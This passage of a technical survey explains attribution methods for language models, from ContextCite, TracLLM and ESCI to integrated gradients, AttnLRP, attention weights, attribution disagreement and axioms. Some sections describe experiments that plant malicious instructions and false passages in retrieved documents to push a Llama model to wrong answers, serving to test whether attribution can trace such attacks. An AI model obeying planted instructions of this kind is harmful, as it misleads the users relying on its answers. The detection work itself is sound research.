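When a language model answers a question from documents in its prompt, users may want to know which passages led to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these from passages that support the answer. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a false answer, that sentence caused the answer but does not support it.

ContextCite is a version of LIME for this task. It works in four steps:

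1. It splits the documents into sources, usually sentences.
2. It draws random subsets of the sources and deletes the rest.
3. For each subset, it runs the model to get the probability P of the original statement and converts this to ln[P / (1 − P)]. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, but this quantity has no limits and so suits a linear formula better.
4. It fits a linear model with a λ term, as in LIME, and uses the weights as scores.

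In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences. Ordinary regression could not find 98 unique weights from 32 results. The λ term makes this possible as long as only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often the case. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects. A linear model would fit less well for sentences that interact like the words in p or q.

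The ContextCite paper tested the method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity. The test measured how far the statement's probability fell when the top-ranked sources were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random removals. The second measure favours ContextCite because the method fits its scores to data from random removals. In a more practical test, ContextCite gave planted instructions the highest score of any source more than 95 per cent of the time.

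Wang and colleagues propose TracLLM, a search procedure for much longer prompts. It divides the text into groups, scores each group with a method such as sampled Shapley values, and keeps the K highest-scoring groups. It then splits each of those in half and repeats the process until only single passages remain. With 200 passages, K = 5 and ten random orderings per round, this takes about 580 runs instead of 2,000, and the prompts get shorter as the search narrows.

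Wang and colleagues also average only the largest additions, for example the top 20 per cent, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning adds nothing when it comes first. Given enough orderings, this would give each word in both p and q a score of 1. This helps find every passage involved, but the scores no longer divide up a total.

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on Llama 3.1 8B by planting five malicious texts per question, which led the model to a wrong answer. In MuSiQue, these were instructions hidden in documents averaging about 11,000 words. In NQ, they were false passages among 50 search results. Precision is the share of a method's selected passages that were malicious.

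| Method | Precision, MuSiQue | Seconds | Precision, NQ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite (500 runs) | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

The first method gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability of the answer. It did almost as well as TracLLM in a small fraction of the time, probably because a single planted text was usually enough to produce the wrong answer, as with p. Leave-one-out fails in this same case. TracLLM should have a clearer advantage when passages work only in combination, as with q. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one passage states Bob's favourite phrase and another tells the model to output it, so neither would have much effect alone.

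*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by explaining a simpler predictor instead of the model. For each token in the documents, it stores the hidden vector of the text just before that token. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the stored vectors closest to the hidden vector at that point and takes a weighted vote among the corresponding tokens, with closer ones counting more. A set of document tokens has value 1 if the vote produces the answer token and 0 otherwise. For N document tokens, computing exact Shapley values for this predictor takes a number of steps proportional to N², rather than 2ᴺ model runs.

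Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11 to 23 per cent over earlier methods at tracing names, numbers and other details to their source. But a document token can add to the vote only if it is the same as the answer token, so TokenShapley could never give "keys" positive credit for "are". It finds where the model may have copied a word from, but not everything that made the model choose it.

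None of these methods can remove what the model learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts and compared how four methods ranked passages before and after. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores from ContextCite, TracLLM and a fast approximation of leave-one-out tended to fall after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

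The function p also describes this case, with the passage as x₁ and the model's memory as x₂, which is always 1. Since p(x₁, 1) is 1 whatever x₁ is, even exact Shapley values would give the passage zero. Trinh and colleagues treat such low scores as a failure. The scores are correct if the question is whether the answer would change without the passage, but they do not show that the passage is irrelevant or fails to support the answer.

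### Models that return only text

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed statement, which many commercial services do not provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, August 2026) presented ESCI, which needs only prompts and responses. ESCI trains two small networks for each model it explains.

The first network learns to give a low number, called an energy, to prompts and responses that belong together. Its training data contrasts the model's real responses with responses from people or other models, and with mismatched pieces of prompts and responses. The second network takes a prompt, a response and one chosen sentence of the response, and selects sentences from the prompt. It learns to select a small set that has low energy with the chosen sentence and to leave out sentences with high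 energy.

Training ESCI takes 20,000 queries to the model, and later explanations take none. A text-only version of LIME needs up to 1,000 queries per prompt. At that maximum, ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

Rezaee and colleagues tested the selections on short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. They ran the model once with only the selected sentences and once without them, and measured how well each new text preserved the chosen sentence. The table gives the first score minus the second, so higher is better. Entailment measures whether the new text implies the chosen sentence.

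| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, entailment | Llama 3.1 8B, similarity | Llama 3.1 8B, log-likelihood | Gemma 2 9B, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 | 0.228 |
| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 | 0.250 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 | 0.180 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 | 0.289 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 | −0.283 |

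LIME did better than ESCI in every column, so the case for using ESCI is that it needs less computation. On entailment, ESCI beat the models' own explanations only for Llama, although Rezaee and colleagues state this advantage without that limit. Simple word matching beat ESCI on two of the three measures for Llama, probably in part because the biographies repeat the wording of the facts.

ESCI also learns mainly from which prompts and responses occur together, not from the effect of removing a sentence. It can therefore select a sentence that usually accompanies similar responses even if it didn't affect this one. For GPT-4o mini, the only commercial model among the three whose responses ESCI explained, the main evidence for ESCI's explanations is that its selections often agree with those of other language models, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

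## Attribution by gradients, relevance propagation and attention

Removing words one at a time takes a separate model run for each word. Researchers with access to the model's internals can score every word at once, using the same backward pass that computes gradients during training. This pass starts from the target score and works back through the layers, calculating how sensitive that score is to each number in the embeddings.

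### Three gradient scores

Let F be the target score and eᵢ the embedding of word i. Each entry of the gradient ∂F/∂eᵢ is the rate at which F changes as the corresponding entry of eᵢ changes.

| Method | Score of word i |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ‖∂F/∂eᵢ‖, the sum of the gradient's entries without their signs |
| Input × gradient | eᵢ · ∂F/∂eᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | (eᵢ − eᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂eᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at e′ + α(e − e′) |

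In the last row, e′ is the reference input, and α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the actual input.

The plain gradient shows how sensitive the score F is to a word, but not whether the word raised or lowered it. Input × gradient gives a signed estimate of how much F would fall if the word's embedding were set to zero, and the estimate is exact if F is linear. Researchers use the same kind of estimate to approximate activation patching inside the model.

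Both scores fail where F is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though x alone moved the output from 0 to 1. The paper introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input to the actual input, then multiplies by the difference between the two inputs. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the difference of 2 gives x the full credit of 1.

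Integrated gradients always accounts for the whole change in the target score, a property known as completeness. To see why, let g(α) be the target score at each point on the line:

g(α) = F(e′ + α(e − e′))

By the chain rule, its rate of change is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (eᵢ − eᵢ′) · ∂F/∂eᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(e) − F(e′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the integrated gradients scores, so the scores sum to F(e) − F(e′). The proof still holds if F has isolated kinks, such as the one at x = 1 above. But completeness fixes only the total, so a method that gave all the credit to the first word would also satisfy it.

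Software replaces the integral with an average over points on the line, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off. For a translation model they needed 100 to 1,000 points.

### The two functions again

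The gradient of p = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is (1 − x₂, 1 − x₁), and the gradient of q = x₁·x₂² is (x₂², 2x₁x₂). At the input (1,1), input × gradient gives (0, 0) for p and (1, 2) for q. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from (0,0) to (1,1), whose points are (α, α). On this line, both entries of p's gradient are 1 − α, which averages ½. The entries of q's gradient are α² and 2α², which average ⅓ and ⅔.

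| Method | p | q | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | How far does the output fall if only this word goes? |
| Shapley value | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | What does this word add on average, if whole words arrive in random order? |
| Input × gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | How fast does the output change, relative to a small proportional change in this feature? |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | (⅓, ⅔) | What is this feature's share if all features grow together from the reference input? |

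Every row is correct for what it measures. With p, deleting either word changes nothing, and neither does a small change to either feature, so leave-one-out and input × gradient both correctly give zeros. With q, (1, 2) means that raising x₁ by 1 per cent raises the output by 1 per cent, while raising x₂ by 1 per cent raises it by about 2 per cent. These are rates of change rather than shares of the output, so they need not add up to its value of 1.

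Shapley values and integrated gradients both divide the total among the features, but they follow different paths from the reference input to the actual input. As Sundararajan and colleagues explain, the Shapley value follows the edges, switching each feature fully on before starting the next, and averages over all the orders. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal, changing all the features together, and the square in q then gives x₂ twice the credit of x₁. If x₂ stands for a word that is either in the text or not, its ⅔ share depends on how the model responds to a half-present word, which never occurs in use.

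Any path that never moves a feature backwards gives scores with the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to features with equal roles. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they propose other sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

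The choice of reference input matters as much as the path. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product x₁·x₂, for which integrated gradients gives (½, ½) from the reference input (0,0) but (0, 1) from (1,0). In the second case x₁ does not change, so it cannot have contributed to the change in output. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero embedding. They acknowledge that it is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a word of no importance. Using it, they found that a question classifier wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

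### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target score at the output and shares it out among the inputs of each layer in turn, until it reaches the words. Suppose a layer computes zⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ, and Rⱼ is the relevance that has already arrived at output j. The basic rule gives input i

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ Wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the output. For z = 2x₁ − x₂ with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the inputs add 4 and −1 to a total of 3. If z has a relevance of 6, x₁ receives 8 and x₂ receives −2.

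The total is still 6, and this preservation of the total is called conservation. If every layer conserves relevance, the word scores add up to the target score. A nonlinear function with one input and one output, like those inside an MLP, passes all its relevance back to its input. A constant such as bⱼ keeps its share of the relevance, so that share does not reach the words.

Sarpong and Commey note that the basic rule gives the same scores as input × gradient in a network that has no constants and whose only nonlinear function is max(0, x). *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) extends this to transformers by writing LRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient. Relevance propagation can therefore use an ordinary backward pass, with different rules at the steps where the gradient is misleading.

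Three steps in a transformer cause problems for the basic rule: products, the softmax and layer normalisation. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived new rules for the first two and gave a mathematical justification for an existing way of handling the third.

Attention multiplies a weight by a value, and both depend on the input. This is a problem for the basic rule, which treats each factor in turn as the input and the other as a fixed number. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the result has a relevance of 2, the rule gives 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, which doubles the total. AttnLRP gives each factor half of the result's relevance. An equal split is also the Shapley value of a product when the reference input is zero, since neither factor adds anything without the other.

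The softmax turns raw attention scores into weights, and even if all N scores are zero, each weight is 1/N. Part of the output is therefore a constant that no score produced. Some earlier versions of LRP forced the scores to absorb this constant too, which could give relevance to a score of exactly zero. The next step back then divided by that zero plus ε, and the relevance exploded. In one example on Llama 2 7B, it reached values around 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP lets the constant keep its share:

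Rᵢ = xᵢ ( Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′ )

Here xᵢ is the raw score, sᵢ is the resulting weight, and R′ is the relevance that arrives at the weights. For example, raw scores of 1.1 and 0 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight and none at the second, the first score receives 1.1 × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.28, the second receives 0, and the constant keeps the remaining 0.72. The method is stable, but its word scores no longer add up exactly to the target score.

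Layer normalisation divides a hidden vector by a measure of its size. Doubling the vector (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the result unchanged, so a linear approximation at the actual input attributes almost nothing to the vector and almost everything to a constant. AttnLRP solves this the way an earlier version of LRP did, by treating the divisor as a fixed number, so that each entry's relevance passes back unchanged.

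AttnLRP's scores depend on how the network arranges its calculation. Its rule for products gives q scores of (⅓, ⅔) when q is computed as a single product of three factors, (¼, ¾) when it is computed as (x₁·x₂)·x₂, and (½, ½) when it is computed as x₁·(x₂·x₂). Integrated gradients gives (⅓, ⅔) in all three cases because it uses only the function's gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues had criticised earlier versions of LRP for giving different scores to networks with identical outputs. This objection is strong if the scores are supposed to explain the output as a function of the input, but weaker if they are supposed to describe the computation, which does differ between the three arrangements.

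### The cost and results of AttnLRP

AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass, plus a little extra arithmetic. Achtibat and colleagues ran integrated gradients with 20 points, which took about 20 times as much computation. Memory is more of a constraint for AttnLRP, because a backward pass has to store intermediate values or recompute them. For a 4,096-token text and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, AttnLRP needed more memory than four 40-gigabyte graphics processors had, whereas methods that only remove parts of the input could still run.

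For Llama 2 7B, Achtibat and colleagues replaced token embeddings with zeros, once from the most to the least relevant token and once in the reverse order. The score is the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output, so higher is better. For the other two models, they measured how often the token ranked most relevant was part of the correct answer in a passage.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, answers found | Flan-T5-XL, answers found |
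|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

CP-LRP is an earlier version that treats attention weights as constants, so no relevance reaches the queries and keys that determine them. Only part of AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP comes from its attention rules. On Wikipedia text, using AttnLRP's rules in the attention layers alone raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and using them for the products inside Llama's MLPs accounted for the rest of the gain. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside attention, which left out the MLPs.

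The method's developers produced these results, and the comparison may be unfair to integrated gradients. Twenty points is at the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend and well below what their translation model needed. The last two columns of the table measure plausibility more than faithfulness, since a model may use other parts of the passage to find the answer.

The same backward pass gives a relevance score to every neuron. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the small model Phi-1.5 completes with "Arctic", AttnLRP identified a neuron that responds to text about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that changing these neurons can change the answer, but the sweets neuron did not help produce the original one.

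### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Attention weights can be read as an attribution because they are positive, add up to one and require no extra computation. Jain and Wallace disputed this reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), using recurrent networks (an older type of language model) with an attention layer. Their argument has two premises, each paired with an experimental finding.

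1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. In the experiments, they often correlated only weakly with gradients.
2. If attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

The first premise assumes that the other measures are right. But those measures also disagree with one another, as the table for p and q shows, so we cannot tell from a weak correlation which measure is wrong.

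Wiegreffe and Pinter challenged the second premise in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights chosen for a single input, with everything else held fixed, may be ones that no trained model would produce. They argued that a fair test requires training a whole model to attend differently. When they did this, the alternative weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model. They also argued that a second explanation refutes the first only if a prediction can have just one explanation. The function p supports this argument, because a model that attends only to the first word and a model that attends only to the second both output 1, and in each case the weights correctly show where the information came from.

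Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply weakens the case against attention weights but does not show that the weights are faithful, and there are more direct reasons to doubt that they are. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a word can influence the output by routes other than attention. Achtibat and colleagues add that the weights are not specific to a prediction, so they would be the same whether one was explaining "are" or "is".

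Attention weights also leave out the content of the value vectors. A head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so a token with a large weight contributes little to the target score if its value vector has little effect on that score. The table uses invented numbers for one head at the last token of "The keys next to the counter" and omits two of the words.

| Word | Raw score | Attention weight | Effect of its value on the target score | Weight × effect |
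|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 5 | 0.66 | +0.1 | +0.07 |
| "keys" | 4 | 0.24 | +2.5 | +0.60 |
| "counter" | 3 | 0.09 | −1.0 | −0.09 |
| "next" | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

"The" gets most of the attention, but "keys" contributes almost nine times as much to the preference for "are".

### Following the vectors that attention moves

Value zeroing (Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) sets one word's value vector to zero in a given layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how far the hidden vectors at other positions move. In the example, zeroing the value of "keys" would remove its +0.60. Unlike deleting the word, this leaves the rest of the text in place and does not redistribute the attention in that layer. But the method measures changes in the hidden vectors, not the target score, so it cannot separate reasons for "are" from reasons for any other continuation. *Faithfulness Evaluation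 for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) also describes it as computationally heavy because it needs many forward passes.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, connect the vectors to the target score. Each layer adds an attention contribution a and an MLP contribution m to the hidden vector, so the final vector at the last token is the sum of all of these and the original embedding e. If U_w is the column of the final matrix that belongs to token w, then

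logit(w) = e·U_w + Σ a·U_w + Σ m·U_w

where the sums run over the layers. Each a is in turn a sum of one vector per position, apart from a constant. The dot product of such a vector with U_w is therefore the amount that this position added to the logit of w in this layer. Adding up a position's amounts over all the layers gives what Ferrando and colleagues call the Logit explanation. Subtracting the scores for "is" from the scores for "are" makes it contrastive.

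This treats the hidden vector at "counter" as if it represented only that word, but after a few layers it also contains information from "keys". An extended version, ALTI-Logit, estimates what share of each hidden vector comes from each input word and divides the credit accordingly. In one of the paper's examples, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" accounts for half of the first hidden vector and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

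Multiplying shares has the same weakness here as in CAGE, because a word's share of a vector may not be the part that affected the prediction. The word scores also leave out the direct contributions of the MLPs and treat the attention weights as fixed, so if the word "next" caused a head to attend to "keys", "next" would get no credit for that.

Ferrando and colleagues tested their method on sentence pairs in which grammar determines the right word, as Yin and Neubig had done. They added sentences with a misleading noun between subject and verb, and a task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to" with the right name. They dropped two sets of sentences because the subjects often came with a word like "many", which also shows that the verb should be plural. They scored methods by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the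 highest-ranked relevant word, so a method scores 1 on an example if it ranks a relevant word first and ½ if the highest is second.

On versions of GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, both explanations matched the linguistic evidence better than erasing words, the plain gradient or input × gradient. ALTI-Logit did best when the relevant word was far from the prediction, especially in subject-verb agreement. In an example where GPT-2 Small had to choose between "has" and "have", ALTI-Logit highlighted the subject, "report", while the three older methods missed it and disagreed with one another. The models usually chose the correct form, so they probably used the relevant word, but the test did not include changing the word or its vectors to confirm this. The comparison did not include integrated gradients.

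Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduced together with a new way of testing attributions, combines attention with gradients. At each layer, it takes the attention output o at the last token and computes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to each entry c of o. The score of word i in that layer is

Hᵢ = max( 0, Σ_c (∂logit/∂o_c) × λᵢ × vᵢ_c )

where vᵢ is the word's value vector and λᵢ its weight. The method then combines the scores from selected layers and rescales them. The logit decomposition multiplies each value by the final matrix and so counts only its direct effect on the logit. The gradient also covers the effect that the value has through later layers, although only as a linear approximation.

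To get the weight λᵢ, Huang and Chan rescale the raw attention scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, instead of using the softmax, which tends to concentrate on very few words. In the example, this raises the weight of "keys" from 0.24 to 0.75 and that of "counter" from 0.09 to 0.5. If the effects in the table come from the gradient, "keys" then scores 0.75 × 2.5 ≈ 1.88 and "The" scores 0.1. "Counter" would score −0.5, but the formula turns negative scores into zero, so the explanation doesn't show that it favoured "is". The rescaled weights also differ from those the model used, so the scores no longer measure each word's contribution to the attention output. Like the simpler Logit explanation, Grad-ELLM gives each position's credit to the word at that position, even in later layers, where the hidden vector also contains information from other words.

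## Why attribution methods disagree, and what axioms can settle

People who need to explain a prediction often run several attribution methods and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods contradict one another. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, since a regression weight from LIME and a Shapley value are on different scales. They instead compared the top-ranked features, their order and the signs of their scores.

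### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both methods select |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k that both put in the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k that both select with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign |
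| Rank correlation | Order of all chosen features, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed) |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order |

If one method's top three words are "keys", "counter" and "next", and another's are "counter", "keys" and "The", feature agreement is ⅔ but rank agreement is zero.

They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, input × gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The data were criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For text, they used a recurrent network that sorted news by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words were in the same position. Across all words, LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. On photographs, agreement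 depended on whether the methods scored segments or pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP correlated at 0.90 on large segments, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad correlated at 0.001 on pixels.

In a second study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the pairs that included it, and input × gradient in 7 per cent of the pairs that included that method. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility. Fourteen participants had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven of them followed a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure of fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent of practitioners resolve disagreements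 arbitrarily or not at all, is therefore based on 12 of these 14 people.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares attributions between models rather than between methods. It reports an experiment with ten copies of DistilBERT, a small model that fills in masked words, each with random noise added to its weights. Token rankings based on attention had an average correlation of 0.637 between copies. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88 per cent changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. When the copies differed by ordinary fine-tuning instead, that share was only 14.5 per cent, so the noise probably overstates how much rankings vary between real training runs. Copies with different weights may also rely on different words, in which case their attributions should differ.

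### Three causes

Two methods can disagree because they compute different quantities. For the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 6), the gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first, while input × gradient is (3, 6), which ranks x₂ first. Both are exact. Krishna and colleagues' results on criminal records fit this explanation. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input × gradient agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed little with each other. The first pair measures rates of change, and the second measures contributions.

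*Contrast-CAT* (2025) documents another such difference in transformer text classifiers. For each method, it compares the ranking of the words for one class with the ranking for another. Raw attention weights gave nearly the same ranking for either class, with correlations close to 1, while several methods that use gradients had correlations below 0.05. These two kinds of method cannot agree closely, because whenever a gradient method reverses a pair of words between classes, a method with one fixed ranking must contradict it for one of the classes. The average Kendall rank correlation (the measure used there) between the two methods can therefore be at most about 0.53, however well each is implemented.

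Methods can also compute the same quantity from different reference inputs. Integrated gradients, for example, splits the credit for x₁·x₂ equally when the reference is (0,0) but gives it all to x₂ when the reference is (1,0). Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching from a zero reference to an average one reversed the sign of most features' scores. Averaging over many references makes the result less dependent on any single one, but someone still has to choose which references to include.

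The remaining cause is estimation error. Suppose an output occurs only when two words are both present, so each has a Shapley value of ½. In a random ordering, a word adds either 0 or 1, so an estimate from 100 orderings has a standard error of 0.05. One run might give 0.54 and 0.46 and the next 0.47 and 0.53, which reverses the ranking of two equally important words. Estimation error explains little of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found, because they increased the number of samples until the scores settled or used far more than usual. For the seven features of the criminal records, they computed the Shapley values exactly.

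*XU-RS* (2026), which scores the parts of multiple-choice questions for a Llama model, checks the effect of the choice of reference inputs separately from estimation error. The first check leaves out each of three collections of reference inputs in turn, and the second repeats the calculation with different random seeds. Among other requirements, the median rank correlation between question sections must be at least 0.90, and the 20 highest-ranked tokens must overlap by at least 75 per cent on average. Passing would show that the scores are stable, but stable scores can still be wrong.

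### A protocol for disagreements

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for anyone faced with two conflicting attributions:

1. Check that both methods explain the same target score and give credit to the same units.
2. Compare what each method treats as an absent feature, including the reference input.
3. Measure each method's estimation error against a run with many more samples or steps.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if the methods match on all of this.

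The steps take little work and would explain most reported disagreements. However, they leave out the path from the reference to the input. With a zero reference, Shapley values and integrated gradients would pass the first three steps on the function q, yet Shapley values give (½, ½) and integrated gradients give (⅓, ⅔), only because they follow different paths. Sarpong and Commey do include the path in the principle behind the protocol, that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share all such choices.

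Disagreement between attribution methods can be evidence about the model, provided you know what each method computes. If a model just adds up separate effects of its features, then leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients give identical scores when they use the same reference. If those scores differ by more than estimation error, the features must interact. For example, a word with a leave-one-out score of zero and a Shapley value of ½ probably has a substitute elsewhere in the text, which you can't tell from either score alone.

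*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. Users then don't have to choose between conflicting explanations, but because training produced the agreement, it is no longer a reason to trust either explanation.

### What the axioms require

An axiom is a property that a method has for every model, so it can be proved once instead of tested case by case. Four are standard:

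- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the change in output from the reference to the input.
- **Linearity:** a weighted sum of target scores gets the same weighted sum of attributions (the additivity condition for Shapley values).
- **Sensitivity:** (a) if the input and the reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score; (b) a feature that the output never depends on gets zero.
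- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.

The table adapts Sarpong and Commey's comparison.

| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Sensitivity (a) | Sensitivity (b) | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Only without interactions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interventional version | Yes |
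| LIME | Not in general | Only if λ = 0 | Only if λ = 0 | Not always | Yes |
| Plain gradient | Only if it keeps signs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Input × gradient | Only if F is linear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LRP | Apart from constants | Yes | Not always | Not always | Not in general |

It is stricter than theirs on three methods. LIME's λ term can shrink a real contribution to zero, and the plain gradient is no longer linear if its signs are dropped. Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a word that has no effect on the model's output, as they did with "These" in "These keys".

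Axioms can rule out some methods. For example, leave-one-out and the plain gradient are unsuitable when the shares must add up to the whole effect. But interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy every axiom in the table and still disagree about q. The uniqueness proofs don't settle which method to use, because they cover different kinds of functions. Shapley's proof applies to functions that depend only on which features are present, while the proofs for integrated gradients apply to functions of continuous inputs. None of the listed axioms determines which reference input to use, either.

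### The impossibility theorem

Satisfying the axioms also doesn't guarantee that the scores answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for one common kind of question, any complete and linear method can do no better than guessing. The theorem concerns what users can infer from the scores of such methods, which include Shapley values and integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a short list of intuitive properties at once, which is a different claim.

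"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the table. It means that if a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, f(x) = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ), then feature j must get the score it would get from fⱼ alone.

The user sees the attribution for an input x and has to decide between two claims about how the output behaves when feature j moves by up to δ, for instance that it rises or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity (in the statistical sense) is the probability of accepting the second when it is true. Both are worst cases over all models for which the claim holds. The theorem states that, whatever rule the user follows,

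specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves a total of 1. The proof needs two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the reference lies outside the range of ±δ at least some of the time.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave as either claim says within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

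Two models with one feature each show the idea. Let the input be 1, the reference 0 and δ = 0.1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls as 2 − x. Completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models, but at x = 1 the output of A is rising and that of B is falling. Suppose the user's rule is to answer "falling" with probability t when the score is 1. The user is then right about A with probability 1 − t and about B with probability t, which add up to 1.

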